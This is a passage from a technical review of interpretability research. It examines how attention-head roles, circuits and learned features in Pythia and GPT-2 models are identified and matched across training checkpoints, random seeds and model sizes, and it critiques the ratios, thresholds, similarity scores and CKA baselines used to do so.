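Tigges and colleagues scored every head in each circuit, added up the scores for each role, and normalised the totals across checkpoints. In most models, induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models learn the greater-than task immediately afterwards. Successor heads appear at around the same time. Name movers appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. These times are similar across model sizes, which suggests that larger models learn the same parts at about the same point in training.

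The totals show when a role is present but not which heads have it. If one head's copy score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while another's rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the total stays at 1.0. A single head with a score of 1.0 gives the same total as ten heads with scores of 0.1. Because the totals include only heads in the circuit, they can fall when a head drops below the circuit's cutoff, even if the head hasn't changed.

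Dividing each curve by its own maximum then removes its absolute level, so a model whose copy scores peak at a total of 0.3 looks as good at copying as one whose scores peak at 6. The normalised curves can support claims about timing, but comparing how strongly a role appears in two models requires the raw totals.

Tigges and colleagues plotted up to five of the strongest heads for each role in Pythia-160m to see directly how heads replace one another. Head 4.6 becomes a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stops being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 is the main successor head until near the end of training, when its score falls and that of head 11.0 rises. The model's performance on the tasks stays steady. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair (the tendency of later heads to compensate when an earlier one fails) may contribute, but they don't establish the mechanism.

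The change in head 4.6 may have been less sudden than it looks. The copy score counts a name only if it is among the top five logits, so if most names slip from fifth place to sixth, the score drops sharply even though the head's weights have barely changed. Plotting the names' average rank or logit would show whether the head lost the behaviour quickly or drifted across the cutoff. The successor score has a similar problem, because it doesn't count the right successor if any other item ranks above it.

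A larger model can also compensate in more ways. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that induction scores mostly change in the same direction across the heads of Pythia-14m, by at most about 0.1. In Pythia-160m, some heads weaken considerably while others strengthen.

### Measuring the steps of the indirect-object algorithm

If heads exchange roles, the algorithm may stay the same or change. To find out which happens, Tigges and colleagues reverse-engineered Pythia-160m's IOI circuit at the end of training. They then measured how much of each step the expected types of head accounted for at earlier checkpoints and in larger models.

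They used path patching, which changes the output of one head, holds the other heads at their original values, and lets the change affect only a chosen set of receivers. The resulting change in logit difference is the effect of that head through those receivers. Working backwards from the answer gives three ratios:

| Step | Receivers | Heads in the numerator | Reported share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
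| Promote the right name or lower the wrong one | Output logits | Name movers, negative name movers, copy-suppression heads | Above 70% |
| Direct the name movers' attention | Name movers | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |
| Detect the repeated name | S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Generally above 50% |

By the paper's appendix, each ratio is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{role}} |e_h|}{\sum_{h} |e_h|}$$

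where $e_h$ is the effect of head *h* through the receivers. The denominator covers all heads that could affect the receivers, but no MLP blocks.

To qualify for the first step, a head needs a copy or copy-suppression score above 10%. To test S-inhibition heads, Tigges and colleagues remove the positional part of a head's signal ("the second name") and keep the part that identifies the name itself ("John"). The head passes if this lowers the logit difference, reduces the name movers' attention to Mary, and increases their attention to John. A head that passed on only the name would fail this test, so the second ratio should drop if a model stopped marking positions and started marking names. For the third step, a head needs an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, and Tigges and colleagues then check its attention pattern by hand.

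They calculated the ratios for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using every checkpoint of Pythia-160m and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. They found no dramatic shifts, even where heads had changed roles, and the ratios were also high in the larger models. The main difference between sizes was that only the Pythia-160m circuit has no duplicate-token heads.

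The measurements begin only after every type of head has appeared in the circuit, so they are evidence that the algorithm persists once it has formed. They can't show whether the model used a different algorithm before then.

The main text also describes the ratio differently from the appendix, as the effect of ablating a group of heads divided by the effect of ablating everything upstream. The two descriptions can give different results when heads have opposing effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) reports an extreme case in Pythia-410m, on a task where the model must infer a rule from four examples. Removing eight heads that support the right answer lowers its log-probability advantage by 0.25, and removing six that oppose it raises the advantage by 0.29. Removing all 14 has almost no effect. A ratio based on joint ablation would give these heads a share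 of about zero, while one based on absolute values would give them a large share.

Using absolute values also has a drawback, because noise doesn't cancel either. Suppose ten classified heads have a combined effect of 4 logits, and every other head has an effect of 0.01 from noise alone. The classified heads' share of the total effect would be 0.75 in Pythia-160m, which has 134 other heads, and 0.52 in Pythia-1.4b, which has 374. The algorithm would look less important in the larger model only because that model has more heads.

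### What a stable ratio can hide

A ratio of 60% leaves 40% of the effect unclassified. If the heads at one checkpoint have a total effect of 5 logits, the known types account for 3 logits. At the next checkpoint, different heads could supply the other 2 in a different way, and the ratio would still be 60%.

The share of the effect that classified heads miss also compounds across steps. At the lowest values reported, name movers and copy-suppression heads account for 70% of the direct effect, S-inhibition heads for 50% of the effect on the name movers, and induction or duplicate-token heads for 50% of the effect on S-inhibition heads. If these shares multiplied, only about 18% of the effect would pass through classified heads at all three steps. This estimate is rough because copy-suppression heads don't depend on S-inhibition heads and the actual shares are mostly higher. But even shares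 of 80%, 70% and 70% would give only 39%.

Two of the ratios can also hide changes among the classified heads, because they pool different roles. A model could switch from duplicate-token heads to induction heads without changing the third ratio, even though the two types detect the repeated "John" differently. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to the word after it. Tigges and colleagues found a difference between Pythia-160m and the larger models by looking at the types separately, and the ratio can't show that difference because it combines them.

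Tigges and colleagues accept that thresholds for role scores can be arbitrary, but argue that the ratios still show how similar the checkpoints are because the same thresholds apply at each one. If unknown heads took over part of the work, the share of the known types would drop, but it stays level. This is a good argument that unknown mechanisms aren't replacing known ones, but it doesn't rule out changes within the unclassified share or between pooled roles.

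A uniform threshold can also exaggerate change. Suppose a name mover provides 20% of the direct effect and its copy score falls from 12% to 9%, crossing the threshold. The head drops out of the numerator, and the ratio falls from, say, 0.75 to 0.55, although the head does almost the same thing. Reporting the ratio at several thresholds would show whether such a drop came from the choice of threshold.

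The rule for induction and duplicate-token heads isn't uniform in the same sense, because it compares each head with the model's average. Some heads are above average in any model, including one with no real induction heads, so the check by hand is very important. If a few heads become much better at induction, they also raise the average, and a weak induction head can fall below it without changing.

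Other papers draw the line elsewhere. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* ranks heads by induction score and keeps the top *K*, where

$$K = \max(\min(K_{\text{elbow}}, K_{0.1}), K_{0.3})$$

$K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers of heads that score above 0.1 and 0.3, and $K_{\text{elbow}}$ is the rank at which the sorted scores bend most sharply. Every head that scores above 0.3 qualifies, and no head below 0.1 does. Whether a head at 0.2 qualifies depends on where the elbow falls, and therefore on the scores of other heads.

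Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate how much head labels vary when the model stays the same. They assigned roles to heads in their five Pythia models from attention on the copying prompts, and 77–87% of the labels were stable when they drew new words. If one head in ten changes role between two checkpoints, the change could therefore be noise. Their "induction score" measures attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which Tigges and colleagues would call a duplicate-token score. When the score instead measures attention to the token the model should copy, 86.9% of heads get the same label. Comparing induction heads across papers requires checking which position each paper used.

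The same threshold is harder to defend across sizes than across checkpoints, because a larger model has more heads that could pass. If 5% of heads passed a test for reasons unrelated to the task, Pythia-160m would have seven such heads and Pythia-1.4b would have 19. Requiring each head to affect the task as well, as Tigges and colleagues do, removes most of them. But finding at least one head of each type is still easier in a larger model, so finding them there is weaker evidence that the algorithm is the same.

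### Larger GPT-2 models

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the roles from GPT-2 small also appear in larger GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Medium, they found every type of head in the original IOI circuit, but the negative movers had a different effect. These heads lower the logit of whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 small, they lower the logit of the right answer and not the repeated name, which hurts performance. In GPT-2 Medium, head 19.1 attends only to the repeated name, so it lowers the logit of the wrong answer, and it is the most important head for the logit difference. Tigges and colleagues found a similar reversal in Pythia, where copy-suppression heads help with IOI.

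Negative movers in the two GPT-2 models differ in where they attend, but a weight-based test would miss this and give them the same label. Two circuits can therefore match by role even though the matched heads push the answer in opposite directions.

Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer for each of two tasks, IOI and Colored Objects, in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. The two tasks' lists share five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 Large has 720 heads and GPT-2 XL has 1,200, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average in either model. The overlap in GPT-2 Large is far above chance, while the lists for GPT-2 XL look unrelated.

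All five shared heads in GPT-2 Large are movers, which copy what they attend to. In GPT-2 XL, four of the ten IOI heads also act as movers on Colored Objects and one acts as a negative mover on both tasks, though none of them is in the top ten for Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the functions stay roughly the same as models grow, but that two tasks are less likely to use the same heads when a network has more paths through it.

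This is plausible, but it rests on five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL. The lists also differ in depth, with the median IOI head between layers 38 and 39 of 48 and the median Colored Objects head between layers 29 and 30. If both tasks drew their top heads at random from a shared pool of 30 movers, the lists would share about three, so either the pool is much larger or the two tasks tend to use different movers. The analysis covers only direct effects on the output, so it does not show whether the larger models detect repetition or suppress the wrong name as the smaller ones do.

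*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) supports the idea that different lists of heads can overlap in function. It looked for the heads behind contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. Searches using different kinds of relation selected different heads but repeatedly found a common component that also worked for other relations.

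### Heads with more than one role

Role tests are easiest to interpret if each head has one job. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites a four-layer transformer in which one head serves several functions depending on context. Ablating such a head shows that it matters, but not which function matters. The review adds that the problem appears to grow with model size. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a word's meaning. In each of several models, including Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, it found a few heads that seem to do both.

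A head can also change its main role during training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that examples in the prompt demonstrate. Across 12 models, many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and function-vector heads contribute more than induction heads to learning from a few examples, especially in larger models. An induction test would show these heads losing their role but miss that they were taking on a more important one. A falling curve for one role, like the one for head 5.9 in Pythia-160m, is therefore weak evidence about what the head does afterwards.

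A head's role can also depend on the task. In Pythia-410m, Han-yu Wang found that a group of heads opposed the right answer on a rule-learning task but supported it on a task of naming antonyms. On a third task, naming a country's capital, the group again opposed the right answer, while one head that had acted like the group on antonyms had little effect. The labels "supports" and "opposes" therefore describe a head on a particular task, so comparing them between models requires using the same task in both.

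In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) kept the facts in the prompt the same and changed only the question. Each prompt stated which connections existed between A, B and C. The question was either whether a path ran from A through B to C or whether A connected directly to C. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head and reduced its influence on another almost to zero.

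They then edited an early activation in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B to switch which fact the model was reading, without changing the written question. The same heads responded to a different fact. To measure how much the connection between two heads had changed, they predicted one head's response to a change in the other. Using measurements from the current task instead of an average over both tasks reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. Two heads can keep their places in a circuit while the relation between them changes, but the size of that change differed greatly between the two models.

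Merullo and colleagues found a case in which a role carries over to a new task but the model doesn't use it well. In GPT-2 Medium, the three inhibition heads from the IOI circuit are active on Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over several colours and slightly hurt performance. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit would predict. This shows that later heads respond to the inhibition signal in the same way on both tasks. The intervention requires knowing the answer in advance, so it doesn't show that the model could reach this accuracy unaided.

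Tests of a head's role in larger models often measure only what the head could do. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) calculates from the weights how strongly a head's attention depends on token position. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, this measure has a rank correlation of −0.55 to −0.74 with the induction score, and the ten strongest induction heads are always in the lowest 7–30% of heads on the measure. Most heads in that range aren't among the strongest, so a low value is at best a precondition for induction. The measure can narrow the search for induction heads in a large model without running the model on any text, but it can't identify them by itself.

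The range of test inputs also matters, because a narrow test can give the same label to a specialised head in a small model and a more general one in a large model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for heads that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words in models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. Heads in the larger model behaved much more consistently when the words' positions or parts of speech changed, so the smaller model's heads may do something simpler that happens to help. Removing heads also hurt the smaller model about 30 times as much, possibly because the larger one has 16 times as many heads and some of them overlap in function.

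## Matching heads between independently trained models

Models of different sizes also start from different random weights, so if the heads of Pythia-160m don't resemble those of Pythia-410m, either difference could be the cause. Training one architecture several times with different seeds helps separate these explanations, because it shows how much heads vary when size and amount of training stay the same. Suppose heads match with an average similarity of 0.75 between seeds of the smaller model, 0.71 between seeds of the larger one, and 0.72 between the two sizes. Size would then explain almost none of the mismatch.

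Two checkpoints of one run share their starting weights, so they will usually be more alike than two models trained from different seeds. When comparing checkpoints, a second run is useful for checking whether a change recurs. For example, head 4.6 of Pythia-160m stopped being a name mover at about 30 billion tokens, but we can't tell from a single run whether name movers tend to move at that stage or this one did by chance.

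### Ten runs at each size

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new Pythia training runs, nine for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original models, this makes ten runs per size, each with the full set of checkpoints. Earlier collections covered fewer sizes or checkpoints. MultiBERTs, for example, has 25 finished models of one size but intermediate checkpoints for only five of them. Each new PolyPythias seed changes both the starting weights and the way documents are packed into training batches, so comparing the runs can't separate the effects of the two.

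Models trained from different seeds also behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some differences between the heads of two seeds may therefore reflect differences in what the models do.

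Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had spikes in their training loss and unusual final accuracy. A random pair of the ten runs has a 38% chance of including at least one of these outliers, so a control with only two seeds can mislead.

Trott used the nine new seeds at four of these sizes to track 1-back heads, which attend to the previous token. In nearly every run, the strongest 1-back head emerged between steps 512 and 2,000. Its location was less consistent, especially between sizes. In Pythia-14m, it tended to form in layer 3 or 4 depending on the seed. The curves of 1-back attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly, so the shared time of onset is better evidence than these correlations.

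Trott also found that peak 1-back attention is higher in larger models. However, the peak is the highest value for any head in a model, and Pythia-14m has 24 heads while Pythia-410m has 384. Even if the values in both models came from the same distribution, the highest of 384 would usually exceed the highest of 24.

### Scoring a head by its best match

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley et al., ICML 2026) measured how often a head in one model has a close counterpart in others. It compared attention patterns, which are tables of how much each token attends to each earlier one. These tables have the same rows and columns in every model that splits text into the same tokens, so they can be compared directly even though the coordinates of activations differ between seeds.

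They start with head *i* in a reference model *m* and head *j* in the same layer of another model *n*. For each prompt, they flatten both attention tables into vectors and take the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the patterns are proportional and 0 if they have no attention in common. They average this over a fixed set of 100 prompts, keep the highest average that any head *j* achieves, and then average over the other models:

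$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\; \max_{j}\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\!\left(A_i^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of models, *P* is the set of prompts and $A_i^m(p)$ is the attention table of head *i* in model *m* on prompt *p*. This is a best-match score, so several heads in the reference model can share a counterpart. The stability of a layer is the average score of its heads.

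Bali and colleagues trained models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLP blocks or none, and two optimizers. The other two are GPT-2 small trained with each optimizer. They trained 50 seeds of each smaller configuration and five of each GPT-2 small configuration, for a total of 1,210 models.

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLP blocks, average stability falls from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rises towards the output. The gap between the most and least stable layers is wider in deeper models, and slightly wider with 8 heads per layer than with 16.

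When Bali and colleagues let a head match any head in any layer, stability rose slightly but the dip in the middle layers remained. The best match for most heads was still in the same layer, though for heads in the middle layers it was often in a neighbouring one. Searching all layers helps in cases like Pythia-14m, where the 1-back head can be one layer higher in another seed. But some rise in stability is inevitable, because each head has 64 possible matches instead of 8.

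*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyses this inflation for searches over pairs of layers, and the same reasoning applies to heads. If candidates had independent, normally distributed similarities with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best match would average 0.54 among 8 candidates, 0.58 among 16 and 0.63 among 64. This could also explain part of the difference between models with 8 and 16 heads per layer.

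### When several heads choose the same match

Suppose models X and Y each have three heads in a layer, with these similarities:

| | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| X2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| X3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Y1 is the best match for all three heads in X, so the average best-match score is 0.85. In a one-to-one assignment, only one of them can be matched to Y1. The best assignment pairs X1 with Y1, X2 with Y2 and X3 with Y3, for an average of 0.58. The best-match score is high even though Y2 and Y3 have no good counterpart in X. Searching from Y to X reveals this problem, because the best-match scores for Y1, Y2 and Y3 are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.35, which also average 0.58. Another simple check would be to report how many different heads in Y the original search returned, which here is one out of three.

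Bali and colleagues say their method removes the need for Hungarian matching, a standard algorithm that finds the best one-to-one assignment without trying every ordering. Because their method takes a maximum, it works without knowing how the heads are numbered, but it doesn't test whether two layers contain the same collection of heads. Merging two transformers requires a separate partner for each head, so *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm to reorder one model's heads first. Four of the paper's five distance measures gave very similar results, but spectral distance did worse, especially for matching larger parts of the model.

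The distinction between one-to-one matching and matching with reuse goes back at least to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015). They trained four image classifiers from different seeds and correlated the activations of neurons in the same layer of two networks. They noted that matching with reuse always scores at least as high as one-to-one matching. Both methods gave many neurons the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six neurons to represent something, such as faces, while the other uses five, so one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

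In the first convolutional layer, 17% of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 92% in the fourth layer and was 75% in the fifth. Li and colleagues then tested whether groups of neurons could match where single ones didn't. They predicted each neuron's activation from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty for using many. Predictions were fairly good in the first two layers, using an average of 4.7 neurons in the first and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for the later layers were poor even without the penalty, so matches could be missing there because the networks learned different representations or because the method didn't find the right combination.

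*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reported a more pessimistic result, finding almost no small groups of neurons in one network that represent the same thing as a small group in another. Whole layers near the output were similar, which the paper attributes to their having to produce the same outputs. Similarity between whole layers is therefore weak evidence that their parts correspond.

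### Redundant and unfocused heads

Bali and colleagues also compared heads within each layer of a single model. Heads in the early and late layers were the most alike, and heads in the middle layers were the most distinctive. The most stable layers are therefore also the most redundant. If a layer has eight nearly identical heads in every model, each head will closely match its best counterpart in another model, but it would also closely match a head chosen at random from that layer.

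One-to-one assignment can still give a high score just because the heads are all alike. If a layer has the same eight identical heads in both models, any assignment scores 1.0. It is more useful to take the average similarity of the matched heads and subtract the average for random pairs, with one head from each model. Suppose the best matches average 0.95 in an early layer and 0.70 in a middle layer, while random pairs average 0.90 and 0.30. The differences are 0.05 and 0.40, so the middle layer has the lower stability score but is the only one where the search finds counterparts that are clearly better than a random choice.

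The score also tends to be higher for heads with unfocused attention. Two heads that spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens have a cosine similarity of 1.0, while two heads that each attend to a single token score highly only if it is the same token. By a rough calculation from the starting weights in Bali and colleagues' configuration files, two heads in untrained models should have a similarity of about 0.8 on a 40-token prompt, compared with 0.70 in layer 5 after training. Training could lower the score just by making attention more focused.

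Replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which adds weight decay to shrink a model's weights during training, clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without them. It had almost no effect on validation performance. Bali and colleagues attribute the increase in stability to slower growth of the weights. They also found that layers with larger query weights tend to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. (Two-layer models provide only two points, so their correlation has to be 1 or −1.) But larger query weights usually make attention more focused, so weight decay could raise the stability score by spreading attention out rather than by making the models learn the same heads. Comparing how spread out attention is under the two optimizers would help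 to separate these explanations.

Prompt length has a similar effect. Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as prompts got longer. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. But some of the fall is built into the measure. If one head attends only to the current token and another spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far, their similarity on a prompt of *T* tokens is

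$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T}{T}}$$

The two heads have a similarity score of 0.68 on 5-token prompts and 0.30 on 50-token prompts, although they do the same things at both lengths. Stability scores from papers that use prompts of different lengths are therefore comparable only with a baseline for each length.

### Baselines for a matching score

Bali and colleagues compare layers with one another but don't report the score that unrelated heads would get. One way to estimate it is to compare each head's pattern on one prompt with the candidates' patterns on a different prompt of the same length. The search should still take the best of the same number of candidates, so that the baseline includes the inflation from searching. An induction head would match much less well after this shuffling, because its pattern depends on which words repeat, while a 1-back head would match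 just as well, because its pattern depends only on position. Comparing a match with this baseline therefore measures how much of the match depends on the prompt's content, so the baseline would be too strict for purely positional heads.

Another baseline compares heads with different roles. A researcher could take an induction head in one model and find the most similar head in the other model among those that fail the induction test. If that head has a similarity of 0.85 and the most similar induction head has a similarity of 0.87, then a similarity of 0.87 is weak evidence that two heads have the same role.

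Baselines from random heads need several draws. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used random heads as controls in an ablation experiment, with the same number per layer as the set under study. In Pythia-1b, the first random set gave a value of 36%, while eight more sets averaged 8%. The paper recommends using at least five sets when a control shows a large or unexpected effect.

### Equal attention, different outputs

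Two heads with identical attention patterns can still have different outputs. A name mover and a copy-suppression head can both attend to "Mary" from the end of an IOI prompt, but the name mover raises her logit and the copy-suppression head lowers it. Trott similarly treats attention to the previous token as necessary but not sufficient for a head to count as a 1-back head.

Cosine similarity can also understate the importance of small amounts of attention. Suppose two heads each give 90% of their attention to the first token of the text and the other 10% to different words. Their similarity is about 0.99. If only the remaining 10% affects the model's output, the score almost entirely reflects attention that has no effect.

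*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) gives some evidence on this from models that process images and text. It trained selected heads to improve comparisons between two images, then repeated the training on control heads that directed a similar total amount of attention from the second image to the first. In three of four comparisons, the control heads did about as well as randomly chosen heads. Total attention was therefore mostly a poor guide to which heads were useful here, though it is a much cruder measure than a full attention pattern.

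Bali and colleagues tested what heads contribute by removing each one and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. They report that unstable heads matter relatively more in later layers. But the correlations within each layer were small and noisy, and with eight heads a correlation has to exceed 0.71 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero. The trend across layers is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the most important heads are the hardest to reproduce.

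### The residual stream and centred kernel alignment

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, whichever optimizer they used. They suggest that models can reach similar intermediate states through different heads. The residual stream has no attention pattern to compare, so they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced for comparing networks.

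CKA asks whether two models agree on which inputs are alike. Let *X* contain one model's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension, and let *Y* contain the other's for the same inputs. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \;\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating or rescaling either set of activations leaves the score unchanged, and the two models can have different widths. This makes CKA well suited to comparing seeds and sizes, and Kornblith and colleagues showed that it could identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds.

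Its main weakness is that unrelated activations can score highly when there are few inputs. Gröger and colleagues show that this chance level, the score expected for unrelated activations, grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For random activations that vary equally in all *d* dimensions, the chance level with *n* inputs is approximately $d/(d+n)$. With 512 dimensions, the width of Bali and colleagues' smaller models, it is 0.84 for 100 inputs and 0.05 for 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore relates the chance level to this smaller effective dimension rather than to width. With an effective dimension of 50, the chance level for 100 inputs would be about 0.33.

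Bali and colleagues used 100 prompts, so their scores could have a high chance level if each prompt supplied one activation vector. They also used nonlinear CKA with an RBF kernel, which compares inputs by distance. It has the same problem, because unrelated points in many dimensions are all about equally far apart, and two tables of nearly equal distances look alike. They also compared scores on different scales, since a CKA score of 0.9 doesn't mean the same as a cosine similarity of 0.9 between attention patterns. A fairer test would apply CKA to the heads' outputs as well and subtract a shuffled baseline from both.

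CKA can also change for reasons that have little to do with function. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2023) found that CKA is sensitive to outliers and were able to change its value without substantially changing what a model does. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations can lower their CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function without a high linear CKA, partly because duplicating or rescaling a feature changes its weight in the score.

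Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling how inputs to one model are paired with inputs to the other. They recompute the score after each of many shuffles and set a threshold τ near the top of the shuffled scores. They set any score below τ to 0 and rescale the scores above it so that the maximum possible score is still 1. If the reported number is the maximum over many pairs of layers, they also take the maximum after each shuffle.

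Subtracting a shuffled baseline can remove an apparent effect of size. *From Plato to Aristotle* compared BLOOMZ language models of increasing size with vision models. The highest CKA over all layers rose with size, with a trend of 0.89, but the trend fell to −0.29 after subtracting the shuffled average. A positive trend remained after the correction when layers were compared at a fixed relative depth. Searching over layers can therefore create a trend that doesn't appear when particular layers are compared, or hide one that does.

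### Models with different numbers of heads

A one-to-one assignment between models of different sizes leaves some heads unmatched. Pythia-160m has 144 heads and Pythia-1.4b has 384, so at least 240 of the larger model's heads will have no partner. The average similarity of the matched pairs doesn't reflect this, so a fuller report would also give the share of heads in each model that have a partner above some minimum similarity. Without a minimum, the assignment pairs every head in the smaller model, however poor the match.

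Some unmatched heads in the larger model may each do part of a job that one head does in the smaller model. Researchers could test this with Li and colleagues' method, which predicts the output of one head from a few heads in the other model. They should check the predictions on new prompts, because a larger model offers more combinations of heads and some will fit the original prompts by chance.

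Layers can be matched by relative depth, which Bali and colleagues define as $r = l/L$, where *l* is the layer and *L* is the number of layers. In their 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer had a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.8. When they arranged the heads from all their configurations by their responses to the prompts, heads at similar relative depths clustered together. This supports looking for a head's match near the same relative depth, but it doesn't show that individual heads there correspond.

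The choice of formula matters most near the input. With $l/L$, layer 1 of 12 lines up with layer 2 of 24. With $(l-1)/(L-1)$, the two models' first layers line up, as do their last layers, but most of the other layers fall between two layers of the other model. Searching a range of depths avoids relying on an exact match. Trott's results suggest that the range should be fairly wide, because 1-back heads can appear in different layers even in models of the same size trained from different seeds.

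A fixed range of relative depth still contains more candidates in a larger model. A range of 0.1 on either side of the midpoint covers three layers and 36 heads in Pythia-160m, but five layers and 80 heads in Pythia-410m. The best match will therefore tend to score higher in the larger model, even if the heads are unrelated. Drawing the same number of candidates from each model or repeating the full search on shuffled prompts would remove this advantage. Running the same search at each size, between models trained from different seeds, would then show how much of the remaining mismatch is due to size.

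## Aligning learned features across checkpoints and models

Heads with matching attention patterns can still pass on different information, so researchers also compare the features in their outputs. This can show, for example, whether an early and a late checkpoint both represent "the subject is plural", even if different heads write it. Researchers have to infer these features by training a second network on the model's activations, and how they train it can create false matches between two models or hide real ones.

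### Sparse autoencoders

An activation in the residual stream of Pythia-1b is a vector of 2,048 numbers, most of which mean little by themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder gives each feature *i* an activation $f_i$, which is zero when the feature is absent. The decoder multiplies the feature's direction $d_i$ (column *i* of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by $f_i$ and adds up the results. Training minimises

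$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty keeps most features at zero on any one token. TopK autoencoders keep only the *k* largest activations instead of using a penalty. The full set of directions is called a dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

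### Two ways to match separate dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so feature 512 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 512 in another. Researchers can match features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. This works for two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model, because they share an activation space. It doesn't work for models trained from different seeds, whose coordinates differ, and cosine similarity isn't defined for models of different widths. Checkpoints from one run start from the same coordinates, but a feature's direction can rotate during training, so low similarity could mean that the feature has disappeared or that its direction has rotated.

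The other way is to run both models on the same text and correlate the features' activations:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t\big(f_i(t),\, g_j(t)\big)}{\sigma(f_i)\,\sigma(g_j)}$$

where $f_i(t)$ and $g_j(t)$ are the activations of feature *i* in one dictionary and feature *j* in the other on token *t*. This needs no shared activation space, so the models can differ in seed and width. But it shows only that two features are active in the same places, not that later layers use them in the same way. It is also unreliable for rare features. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 appears about ten times in a million tokens, so a few coincidences can produce a good match.

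The correlation between two features is also limited when one is broader than the other. Suppose one model has a feature for all plural nouns, active on 2% of tokens, and the other has a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, active on 0.5%. If both features are either on or off, their correlation is only 0.50, even though the broad feature is on whenever the narrow one is. This often matters when dictionaries differ in size, because several specific features in a large dictionary can replace one general feature in a small one.

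### How much changes with the seed alone

As with circuit discovery, repeating the autoencoder training on the same checkpoint shows how much of a mismatch is noise. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the output of the sixth MLP block in Pythia-160m. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed.

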